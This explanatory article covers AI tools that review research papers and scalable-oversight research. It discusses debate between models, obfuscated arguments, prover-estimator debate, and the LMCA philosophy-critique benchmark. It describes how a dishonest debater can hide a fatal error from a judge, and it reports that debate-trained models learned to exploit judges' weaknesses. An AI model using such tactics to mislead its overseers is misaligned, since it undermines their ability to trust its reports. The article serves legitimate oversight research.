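In November 2025, authors preparing papers for STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, could get feedback from an earlier version of Google's tool before the deadline. STOC reviewers rarely check proofs in full. The tool looked for calculation errors, misused inequalities and logical gaps, and gave each author a summary of the paper, a list of possible mistakes and a list of minor corrections. Woodruff told authors in *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC* that taking part was optional and that the committee choosing the papers would not see the reviews. Authors had opted in for more than 80% of the papers submitted by the end of the trial, according to Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2025) in *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists*.

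Jayaram and colleagues surveyed 124 authors, of whom 97% would use the tool again and 92.7% found it very or mostly helpful. One described an "embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months", and fixing it meant changing or adding seven or eight pages. Of those surveyed, 11.6% said that the tool had found a significant theoretical error that took them more than an hour to fix.

Only 55.8% of respondents said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual. Authors complained that the tool misread files, relied on outdated knowledge and wrongly called proofs incorrect. If everyone answered both questions, at least 37% of respondents found the feedback helpful without considering it mostly factual. Feedback with many false objections can still be helpful because an author knows the proof well enough to dismiss many of them quickly, and finding one fatal error before the deadline can make up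 for a lot of wasted reading.

The survey can't measure the tool's recall, because authors could report only the errors they knew about, and an author whose error the tool missed would probably still believe the paper was sound. The 11.6% corresponds to about 14 authors. The tool therefore caught 70% of the papers with a serious error if there were 20 among the 124, but only 20% if there were 70. The respondents were also volunteers, and those the tool had helped may have been more likely to reply, so the 11.6% may not hold for everyone who took part.

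The organisers could have planted errors in some of the papers and measured recall on those errors. They could also follow the papers for several years and count the mistakes that people find, though this would leave out any that nobody notices.

A later trial at ICML, a machine-learning conference, has the same limitation. ICML says the tool gave feedback on about 4,500 papers. Among ICML authors who responded and had theoretical results, 35.4% said the tool had found significant gaps, according to ICLR, which now offers it to its own authors. Jayaram and colleagues suggest that ICML papers may be less rigorous than STOC papers. But the organisers had also changed the tool between the trials, and a different group of authors chose to respond.

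### Model reviews compared with human reviews

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent comparison of individual objections from human and AI reviewers. In the study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 objections to 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some objections came from the journals' published reviews, and the rest came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models reviewed the manuscripts as they stood before peer review. They could inspect supplementary files and run code, but the researchers blocked the publishers' websites so that the models couldn't find the human reviews.

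A scientist from the paper's subfield first decided whether each objection was correct and clearly stated. If it was, the scientist rated its significance and then, unless the objection was trivial, judged whether the evidence was sufficient. The scientists also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Objections that were correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
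|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

All three models had a significantly higher share of incorrect objections than the best human reviewer. GPT-5.2 leads in the last column partly because the instructions limited the models to five objections per paper, while the human reviewers had no limit and often included minor points. In absolute numbers, the top-rated humans raised more than twice as many objections that met all three standards as GPT-5.2 did.

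The study also helps to explain the low precision in SPOT. About 26% of the models' objections did not appear in any human review of the same paper, but the scientists judged 81.8% of these correct, about the same share as for the other objections. A test that treated the human reviews as a complete list of valid objections would have counted all of that 26% as false.

The models often erred because they were unfamiliar with a subfield's conventions, lost track of material across a long paper and its supplements, or treated a minor issue as a serious one. The second problem resembles o3's confusion over the two acid concentrations.

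### Why significance and novelty are harder to check

Readers can often test an objection to an equation. For the theorem about graphs, four numbers were enough to settle the objection, and anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same result. Judging an objection about a paper's significance requires knowing what the paper is for and who will rely on it.

Kim and colleagues reprint a model's review of a paper on a method for simulating molecules. The model objected that the paper's code could fail if two of the stored molecular states became nearly identical. When the model ran the calculation on an extreme case, the code crashed. Like the reproducers for curl, the crash confirms that the code can fail, but whether the flaw matters depends on how often such states occur in realistic simulations.

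Novelty is easier to disprove than to establish. A critic who claims that a result is old can cite the earlier paper, and a reader can at least check that it exists. But experts may disagree about whether the earlier result is similar enough to make the new one unoriginal, and a failed search doesn't show that nobody had the idea before.

Expert ratings suggest that significance is harder to judge, though less clearly than they first appear to. When two scientists rated the same objection, they agreed about its correctness 85.8% of the time and about its significance 59.9% of the time. But most objections were correct, so two people who handed out verdicts at random in the same proportions would agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula

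κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.28 for the scientists' ratings of correctness and 0.31 for their ratings of significance. These values imply a chance agreement of about 80% on correctness and 42% on significance. By this measure, the scientists agreed no better about correctness than about significance. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, because kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all the ratings are the same. AC1 is 0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance. The significance scale also had three levels instead of two, which makes exact agreement less likely.

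Bianchi and colleagues had the same difficulty even with objective mistakes. Of the 263 mistakes they confirmed, the checker had marked 76 as substantive and the researchers marked 86, but only 62 were marked by both. The researchers also disagreed with one another about which mistakes were substantive.

### Donald Knuth's moratorium

The computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, has invited readers to report errors in his books for more than fifty years. In November 2026 he suspended the practice, announcing in *Moratorium* (Knuth, 2026) that he would not look at reports submitted after November 25 until he had posted an updated list of known errors for the relevant book. He insists on verifying every report himself, and he receives more than he can read, which he blames on the rise of language models.

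From a random sample, Knuth concludes that the vast majority of recent reports repeat errors that other readers had already submitted. He doesn't say that the reports are false. An updated list of known errors would let readers check for duplicates before they write to him. The curl team had the same problem with duplicates, which a result from Kim and colleagues may help to explain. When they compared objections from two different models, about 21% of the pairs made the same criticism of the same thing, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers.

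Knuth's *Recent News* (2026) credits a reader, Soojin Nam, who used Claude to find a serious bug in a program Knuth had put online around 2001 and told him how to fix it. On the same page, Knuth asks readers to tell him when they have carefully checked certain difficult exercises and believe they are entirely correct. Nobody has reported an error in them, and he suspects this is because nobody has checked them closely.

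## Debates in which a second model answers the objection

In most of the cases so far, a person had to find out which of a model's objections were false. Debate gives part of this work to a second model, which tries to refute an objection before a person judges it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems in *AI safety via debate*. They reasoned that if an answer can have a flaw that a person won't notice, so can the objection to it and the reply to that objection.

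"AI safety via debate" proposes that two equally capable models answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the models for winning. In one example about where to go on holiday, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Without Bob's reply, the traveller might have chosen Alaska for a bad reason.

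If Bob had said nothing, his silence would have been some evidence that the objection was sound, since he had the ability and an incentive to refute it. This inference relies on the proposal's central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show where the claim holds. Leike and colleagues asked whether the claim would hold for statements that people can't easily check, and whether people could judge debaters who were much more persuasive than them.

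With more turns, the earlier formula for criticism, ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), becomes ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … φ, where x₀ is the work, x₁ an objection and x₂ a reply. If the debaters play perfectly, a judge who can make only quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a trillion and gives the count for each half of the range. Bob says which half is wrong, and they repeat the process on that half. After about forty halvings, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. This method requires Bob to know at each step which half contains the error.

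### Two debates about short stories

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story but the judge couldn't. Each debater had to defend one of two answers, and a program marked whether their quotes appeared in the story.

The correct answer to one question was that a girl called Teena joins her friend Eddie on a hike to look for uranium. The wrong answer was that he teaches her about isotopes on the hike. The debater defending the wrong answer objected that the hike was also a lesson, and quoted a real passage in which Eddie talks about uranium atoms. The other debater replied that Eddie said this at dinner after the hike, and quoted Teena's mother asking him what a radioisotope was. The first debater never found a passage that placed the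 lesson on the hike. The judge chose the correct answer with 85% confidence.

Another debate was about what a character called Paul was doing in Tangier. In the story, Paul says he is researching sources of meat, and the narrator says he is scouting for thrill-seeking tourists. One debater attributed the narrator's words to Paul. The other correctly objected, but the first insisted that Paul had said them. The judge couldn't tell who was right and chose the wrong answer, with 55% confidence.

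The program had confirmed that the words were in the story, but not who said them. Paul frowns right after the line about tourists, so the honest debater could probably have exposed the false claim by quoting a little more of the passage. Instead, it kept repeating Paul's line about meat. Khan and colleagues found that human judges most often got a debate wrong because the honest debater argued weakly, usually by choosing quotations badly.

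### When the judge lacks information

Khan and colleagues compared debate with no help and with a single adviser, a model that argued for one answer while the judge or another model questioned it. The adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges chose the correct answer this often:

| Help for the judge | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Single adviser | 78% | 54% |
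| Debate | 88% | 76% |

In an earlier study, people who could read the stories answered 89% of such questions correctly, so human judges did almost as well with a debate as people who had the text. Selecting more persuasive arguments made model judges more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. The debate result is encouraging, because training models to win debates would also make them more persuasive.

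These results depend on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a debater could make up a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right. The debaters' only advantage over the judge was that they had the text. A model might instead know more than its judge because it reasons better, and it can't prove that by quoting a passage.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and language models as judges. When the debaters had an article that the judge lacked, debate was better than no help for all but the weakest judge, though giving the judge the article worked better still. On text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, including mathematics and logic, debate helped GPT-3.5 but made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0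 Pro. It reduced the accuracy of the weakest judge and of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself.

Debate consistently beat the single adviser, but that adviser was wrong half the time, which made it easy to beat. Kenton and colleagues therefore also had the model argue for the answer it would have chosen itself, which was correct 71% to 88% of the time, depending on the type of task. With a single adviser, wrong answers convinced judges about as easily as right ones. When a second model argued against the chosen answer, judges rejected wrong answers much more often, but they also rejected more right ones.

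### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

Debate has also helped people who began with false beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after they heard a single adviser.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and had no hidden text to quote. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but did not change significantly after advice from a single adviser (51.25% before and 48.75% after).

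The improvement is less impressive given that the debate group started ten points lower, and so had more mistakes to correct, and finished not far above the 50% that guessing would give. A weighted vote among several judges did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The results were mixed for model judges. In one set of tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the fall was not statistically significant. Adding more model judges didn't significantly help. When copies of the same model discussed a debate, an outnumbered judge was more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one.

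*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. One model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge also checked the critic's claims. In two pairings where debate had no effect, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also did much less checking when given a critique, and treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself.

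In the same experiments, removing the replies made no measurable difference, and a single critique provided most of the benefit of a debate. Kenton and colleagues similarly found that three rounds of debate were no better than one, in which the debaters had not yet seen each other's arguments. These results count against the idea that an objection becomes more trustworthy once an opponent has had a chance to refute it. Replies may have added little because a judge can often check an objection to a short program without one, or because the models in these experiments had not been trained to find the best reply.

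Irving and colleagues proposed debates between models trained to win. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gives some support to this training. Carro and colleagues also cite two experiments from 2026. In one, training through debate improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, debate training reduced reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended.

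Most studies of debate measure only whether the judge reaches the right verdict. Recchia and colleagues point out that these studies rarely check whether a judge who rejects a flawed solution has identified the real flaw. Accurate verdicts are therefore only indirect evidence that debate separates good objections from bad ones.

### Errors that neither debater can find

An honest debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe finding this problem in 2020 while running debates between people, with many of the debates about physics. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments.

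Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a number so large that factoring it is impractical. A quick test shows that it is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that it is prime can pick a number X and argue that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above it. At least one of these two claims is false, but the honest debater would have to know something about the factors to say which.

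The dishonest debater can keep dividing the range. Suppose ten halvings produce 1,024 ranges, only one of which contains a factor. An honest debater who has to guess at each step will reach the false claim in about one debate out of 1,024. In the others, the judge will check a true claim.

A judge can't solve this by rejecting every long argument that might contain an error, because long honest arguments might contain one too. If each of an argument's 30 steps independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the argument has a 26% chance of containing an error. In the physics debates, some honest arguments had about 30 parts before they were half written out.

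Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example would fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater could explain that a proof that the test works is much easier to check than a claim about factors. For the physics questions, however, they found no reliable way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. A dishonest debater can build an obfuscated argument by adding plausible claims, each of which would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong, five independent claims of this kind have only about a 3% chance of all being true, but the opponent may not know which are false.

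Writing out the whole argument for a judge to check would avoid the problem, but it may be impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation that is short for an AI system can be far too long to write out in steps a person could judge.

### Estimating where the error might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the error. It works roughly as follows:

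1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and divides her argument for it into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true. He can also say how the claims are related, for example that exactly one of them is false.
3. Alice picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then divides that claim into smaller ones, and the process repeats.
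4. At the end, a person judges one small claim. Alice gains if Bob's probability was wrong in the direction she named and loses if it was wrong in the other direction. Bob's score is the opposite of hers.

Alice can also score in earlier rounds if she correctly identifies an inconsistency between Bob's probabilities in one round and the next.

Suppose that Alice's argument has ten claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. In an ordinary debate, Bob would have to guess and would miss the false claim nine times out of ten. Here he can give each claim a 90% probability and say that one of them is false, so the argument fails. If Alice picks a claim and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average she gets

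0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Alice can gain only if she knows more than Bob about where the error is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, with computing power comparable to hers, can always choose probabilities that prevent her from gaining much this way.

It is hard to ensure that Alice can still win with a correct argument. She needs a stable argument, in which small doubts about individual claims don't create a large doubt about the conclusion. If each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ · ε, where ρ is a fixed number.

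In one example, the claim is that a majority of studies find that a drug works, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4. If each favourable study has a 2% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most an 8% chance of being wrong. An argument that needs all ten of its claims to be true has ρ = 10, so the same 2% chance of error per claim could give its conclusion up to a 20% chance of being wrong.

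An honest Alice can guarantee herself an average score of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the argument is divided. With three divisions, this is 1/256 for ρ = 4 but only 1/10,000 for ρ = 10. Bob's estimates must be accurate enough to detect such small differences, which takes much more computation. The method therefore suits conclusions with many separate pieces of evidence better than long proofs in which every step is essential. Alice can lose even when she is right if she has no stable argument.

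The proof also assumes that an honest Alice can correctly answer every smaller claim in her argument, and that the final human judgement is correct. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis in which systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. The July 2026 version of the paper reports an error in an earlier version's main theorem, caused by how that version defined stability.

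### Questions whose answer nobody knows

Researchers could score these debates only because they already had the answers. Khan and colleagues' debaters had read the story, and a program could mark the coding problems. The experiments are therefore evidence that debate can help a judge learn what a debater knows or can work out, but not that it can settle a question when neither debater knows the answer. Irving and colleagues made a similar point with a coin toss, which nobody can usefully debate if the coin is never revealed.

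Debate could still help with parts of an open question. If a critic misquotes a philosopher or makes an invalid inference, an opponent can point to the original passage or give a counterexample. The judge can check either without knowing the answer to the larger question.

An objection that nobody refutes is harder to interpret. Suppose half of 100 objections are true, and a debate leads the judge to dismiss 80% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones. The judge then keeps 45 true objections and 10 false ones, so 82% of the remaining objections are true. If the opponent can refute only 20% of the false objections, the judge keeps 40 of them and the same 45 true ones, and the share falls to 53%. Researchers can't measure these rates directly on an open question. They could measure them on questions with known answers, but an opponent that is good at finding a passage in a story may be much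 worse at finding the reply to a new philosophical objection.

Prover-estimator debate doesn't remove this difficulty, because its guarantee for honest arguments requires a prover who can answer all the smaller claims. If nobody can, Bob may have good reason to assign them low probabilities, and a true conclusion can lose. Alice's loss would then show only that she couldn't support her answer well enough, not that the answer is false.

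## Rating criticism of arguments that have no agreed answer

A philosopher can often recognise a bad objection to a theory without knowing whether the theory is true. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) relied on this to test how well language models judge criticism on questions that nobody has settled, such as whether people have free will. For the dataset, called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), researchers who work on such questions rated hundreds of critiques by hand. A model rates the same critiques, and its score depends on how closely its ratings match theirs.

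The researchers call a question conceptual if nobody can confirm the answer and there is no accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by arguing about it. The Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, isn't conceptual because a proof would settle it. Many subjects contain both kinds of question. For example, which properties a voting system should have is a conceptual question, but whether any system can have all of them is a mathematical one.

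LMCA's premise is that people can agree on how good an objection is while disagreeing about the argument's conclusion. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, roughly the view that the right action has the best total consequences for everyone. Bob could object that it conflicts with common moral intuitions, or that it breaks down when the amount of good at stake is infinite. Both objections are sensible if Alice hasn't addressed them, whatever one thinks of utilitarianism. If Alice had limited her claim to finite cases, the objection about infinity would be almost irrelevant.

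Cooper and colleagues support the premise by pointing out that philosophers have settled few of their large debates, but that both sides often accept the same arguments as important. This is only suggestive, because two people can agree that an argument is important and still disagree about how much it weakens the position it targets. The ratings themselves provide a better test.

### The seven ratings

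The 2025 edition of LMCA contains 951 critiques of 442 positions. A position is a claim or an argument, on a topic such as ethics, decision theory, politics or AI safety. The researchers adapted many positions from books, blogs and magazines, and models wrote about half of the critiques. Rating a critique of a short position took about 5 to 15 minutes. Each rating runs from 0 to 1:

| Rating | What it measures |
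|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique asserts is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can tell what the critique means |
| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing to the criticism |
| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one point |
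| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

Separate ratings avoid a problem McAleese and colleagues had in comparing critiques of code when one found a serious bug but also made a false claim. In LMCA, a nitpick can get a perfect rating for correctness but a very low one for centrality. A critique with one very strong argument and nine bad ones keeps its full rating for strength but loses most of its rating for correctness.

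Strength and centrality together give the share of the position that the critique refutes:

share refuted = strength × centrality.

For example, suppose someone argues that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would make Z true. Z then has a 75% chance. If X is false, the chance of Z falls to 50%, which is a third lower, so an attack on X has a centrality of about 1/3. A critique that makes X half as likely has a strength of 0.5, and the product of centrality and strength is 1/6. A direct calculation gives the same result, with the chance of Z falling by one sixth, from 75% to 62.5%.

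Multiplying centrality by strength also removes a common source of disagreement between raters. Suppose a critique of approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, says that the system fails an extremely important criterion. The system does fail it, but the criterion doesn't matter much. One rater might think the critique attacks the claim that approval voting meets every important criterion. That claim is central but the critique hardly weakens it, so the rater gives 0.9 for centrality and 0.1 for strength. Another might think the critique attacks the claim that approval voting meets this particular criterion, and give 0.1 for centrality and 0.9 for strength. Both products are 0.09, even though the separate ratings are far apart. Cooper and colleagues therefore use only the product when they compare raters or score models.

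Under the instructions, a critique also earns no credit for remarks that would fit almost any argument. Raters normally give a strength of 0 to "The position does not justify its claims", to an appeal to what most philosophers think, and to a point that anyone who held the position would obviously have considered, such as that a policy might have unspecified downsides. If a position is ambiguous, raters give most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. But a critique of a proposed method keeps its full strength even if a small change to the method would avoid the problem.

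For the overall rating, a rater starts from the product and adjusts it for insight, clarity, errors and padding. A score of 0.5 means the critique poses a significant problem for the position. A complete refutation might also get only 0.5 if the text around it is unclear and full of mistakes.

### A plausible objection that fails

One position in the dataset concerns an old question in ethics, whether anyone can derive a claim about what people ought to do purely from claims about what is the case. It offers this argument:

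1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie has a moral duty to marry Madeline.

According to the position, both premises are purely descriptive, so the argument derives an "ought" from an "is".

One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The word does appear, but only in a report of what Aunt Dahlia believes. Someone who thinks that nobody has any moral obligations could accept the premise, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God. Three experts rated the critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall.

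Another critique objects that the second premise is itself a claim about what people ought to do. The argument works only if that premise means, among other things, that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes people ought to do something, they ought to do it. The same experts rated this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

Claude Opus 4 gave the failed objection 0.9 overall and a perfect score for correctness. In its reasoning, it noted that the first premise describes a belief, which is why the objection fails, but it still concluded that the premise "smuggles in normative content." Cooper and colleagues describe this as one of the model's largest mistakes and a fairly typical case of a model reaching a wrong conclusion without thinking very much. Models reasoned more thoroughly when the prompt included examples of rated critiques, which prevented some of these failures.

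The experts could reject the failed objection without deciding whether an "ought" can ever follow from an "is". Their near-perfect scores for the other critique are less neutral, because a philosopher who defended the position's explicit claim that the second premise is descriptive would rate that critique lower. It may be easier to agree that an objection fails than that it succeeds.

### How well models ranked the critiques

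The paper's main score depends on whether a model ranks critiques of the same position in the same order as an expert. A mistake counts for more if the expert saw a large difference between the critiques. Suppose an expert rates two critiques 0.45 and 0.43. A model gets an error of 0.02 if it prefers the one rated 0.43, 0.01 if it rates them equally, and 0 if it agrees with the expert's order. The expert might easily have reversed such close ratings on another day, so the mistake hardly matters. The main rater gave the two is/ought critiques 0 and 1, so a model that reversed those would get an error of 1.

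The researchers averaged the errors for each position and then across positions. In 2025, they compared more than 40 models with the main rater on 856 pairs of critiques:

| Model | Weighted ranking error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.158 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |

GPT-5's error of 0.080 means that it got roughly 23% of the comparisons wrong, not 8%, weighting each by the strength of the expert's preference. Random ratings put a pair in the wrong order half the time, so their error of 0.173 implies that the average difference between two critiques was about 0.35. GPT-5's error is 23% of that. The 95% intervals extend about 0.02 either side of each figure, so the order of the top few models is uncertain.

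The models were worse at rating how good a critique was in absolute terms. The average overall rating in the dataset was slightly above 0.3, and only a few of the best models had a lower average squared error than a program that gave every critique that rating.

Extended reasoning made little difference. With it, Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train this kind of reasoning mostly on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy. The standard prompt already asked every model to think step by step, so these results don't show that models judge arguments equally well without reasoning.

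*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a forum post from August 2026, includes a small test closer to that second question. Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.065 when it gave a rating immediately and 0.050 when it reasoned first. For Qwen 3.6-27B, a much smaller model, the error fell only from 0.108 to 0.100.

### How closely the raters agree

These scores mean little unless other experts would have given similar ratings. To check, Cooper and colleagues drew a random sample of 52 critiques. Four people rated all of them, a fifth rated the first 43, and a sixth rated the first 23. They worked separately, then spent seven or eight hours in two meetings discussing their differences. Under the instructions, they could change a rating only because of a point about the argument, not just because others disagreed.

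For this comparison, the researchers used a different measure, which takes in all seven ratings. If Δ stands for the absolute difference between two raters, the distance between them is

0.5 Δ(overall) + 0.2 Δ(strength × centrality) + 0.1 Δ(correctness) + 0.1 Δ(clarity) + 0.05 Δ(dead weight) + 0.05 Δ(single issue).

If the human rating for clarity is below 0.5, only the overall and clarity ratings count, because a rater can't reliably say how strong a critique is without understanding it. The final ratings, averaged across the raters, served as the best available answer:

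| Ratings | Distance from the final average |
|---|---|
| Individual raters before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Individual raters after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

GPT-5's ratings were further from the final average than any person's had been before the raters talked. But the comparison favours the people, because the average includes their own final ratings. For example, a rater who differs from the average of the other five by 0.12 is only 0.10 from the average of all six. The people's lead was also less clear on the 23 critiques that all six rated, where their initial ratings were between 0.064 and 0.149 from the final average and GPT-5's were 0.153 from it.

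A larger comparison avoids the problem with the average. Emery Cooper, the main rater, and Caspar Oesterheld both rated 209 critiques. Oesterheld's ratings had a distance of 0.139 from Cooper's first ratings, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5's. Two other raters, who covered 127 and 103 critiques, were also closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was, by 0.045 and 0.060. In 2025, the best model therefore agreed with an expert somewhat less closely than other experts did.

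Some of the differences between people's ratings came from simple slips. Cooper's first ratings of the 52 critiques were at a distance of 0.123 from the final average. She then rechecked most of them before seeing other people's ratings, and the distance fell to 0.077. She could consult the best models' ratings while rechecking, but thought rereading helped much more. A model that disagrees with an expert's first rating may therefore sometimes be right.

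Discussion brought the raters closer on most of the critiques that had divided them, and afterward their ratings differed by at most 0.3 on the vast majority. This is a loose definition of agreement, since 0.3 could separate a critique that poses a significant problem from one that nearly refutes the position. But the raters also largely agreed on the strength of one critique while holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was true, which is direct evidence for the premise, though from only one case.

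### Three disagreements that discussion did not settle

Large differences remained on three critiques. In one case, the raters read the text differently and continued to find each other's readings implausible.

Another critique addressed the position that a lack of money doesn't make people less free, only less able to use their freedom, because only active interference by others can make someone unfree. It compares a person born without legs with one whose government removed their legs just after birth. Both live with the same constraint for almost their whole lives, so according to the critique it is odd to call the first free to walk and the second unfree. The four overall ratings were 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. Readers' intuitions about freedom affect both how convincing they find the comparison and whether they accept the position, so their ratings of the critique aren't independent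 of whether they agree with its conclusion.

The last disagreement concerned a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. Anyone who proposes forced relocation has presumably thought of this objection and decided that equality matters more, in which case the critique adds little. But the objection appears nowhere in the position, and a rater could reasonably treat that as a serious gap.

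Cooper and colleagues found that, across the whole dataset, differences in interpretation caused far more disagreement than differences over conclusions. Model-written critiques can be particularly hard to interpret. Some make a correct point and then give an example that misunderstands it, and the raters disagreed about how much credit to give the point.

### One main rater and a recognisable style

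Cooper rated almost every critique, so a model's score mostly measures how well it predicts one person's judgement. The other raters were close collaborators or colleagues who had discussed the work with her, and they followed the team's detailed instructions. Experts with a different philosophical background might agree with one another just as much but give different ratings. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that another group might disagree more about conclusions.

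Cooper also used the strongest models to find which of her own ratings to recheck. This can correct mistakes, but it could also bring her ratings closer to those models' ratings. She would be less likely to notice a mistake that the models also made.

Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could also score well on the dataset just by picking up on signs of who wrote a critique. Model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong. Raters did not see the source, but they could often tell when a model had written the text. A better test would include strong and weak critiques of each position in the same style, but many positions in the 2025 edition had only one critique or only bad ones.

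### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

The dataset had grown and its scoring had changed by August 12, 2026, when *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combined the dataset with two other tests. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the LMCA score is now the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100.

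| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 442 | 560 |
| Critiques | 951 | 1,461 |
| Expert ratings | 1,458 | 2,140 |
| Main score | Weighted ranking error | Correlation × 100 |
| Better scores are | Lower | Higher |
| Random ratings | 0.173 | 0 |

Nobody can convert the correlation into the ranking error, or the reverse, without the ratings, because the correlation compares critiques of different positions while the ranking error compares only critiques of the same position. The correlation also doesn't penalise a model for being too generous. A model that rated every critique 0.2 higher than the experts did would still get a correlation score of 100. Readers could use its ratings to choose which critique to read first, but the ratings would be unreliable for judging whether any critique is worth acting on.

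The LMCA score makes up 60% of the index. ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's answers are consistent with one another, makes up 20%. The other 20% comes from DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory. Many of these questions involve an agent dealing with near copies of itself or with accurate predictions of its own behaviour.

Human ratings are noisy, so even an ideal judge would not match them perfectly. Cooper and colleagues estimate that it would score about 85 on LMCA. With perfect scores on the other two tests, its index score would be

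0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score as of August 10, 2026, at 73.6 (95% interval ±2.1). The index combines LMCA with ACCoRD and DTBench, so this is not its LMCA score. Even if Opus 5 had answered every DTBench question correctly, its weighted average on LMCA and ACCoRD would be 67. Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the DTBench questions right, so most of the remaining room for improvement is in the other two tests.

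Index scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. If this continues, Cooper and colleagues loosely expect LMCA scores to start nearing their ceiling around August 2027. General ability seems to be an imperfect guide to the ranking, since Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash led their companies' models on many other tests but not on the index.

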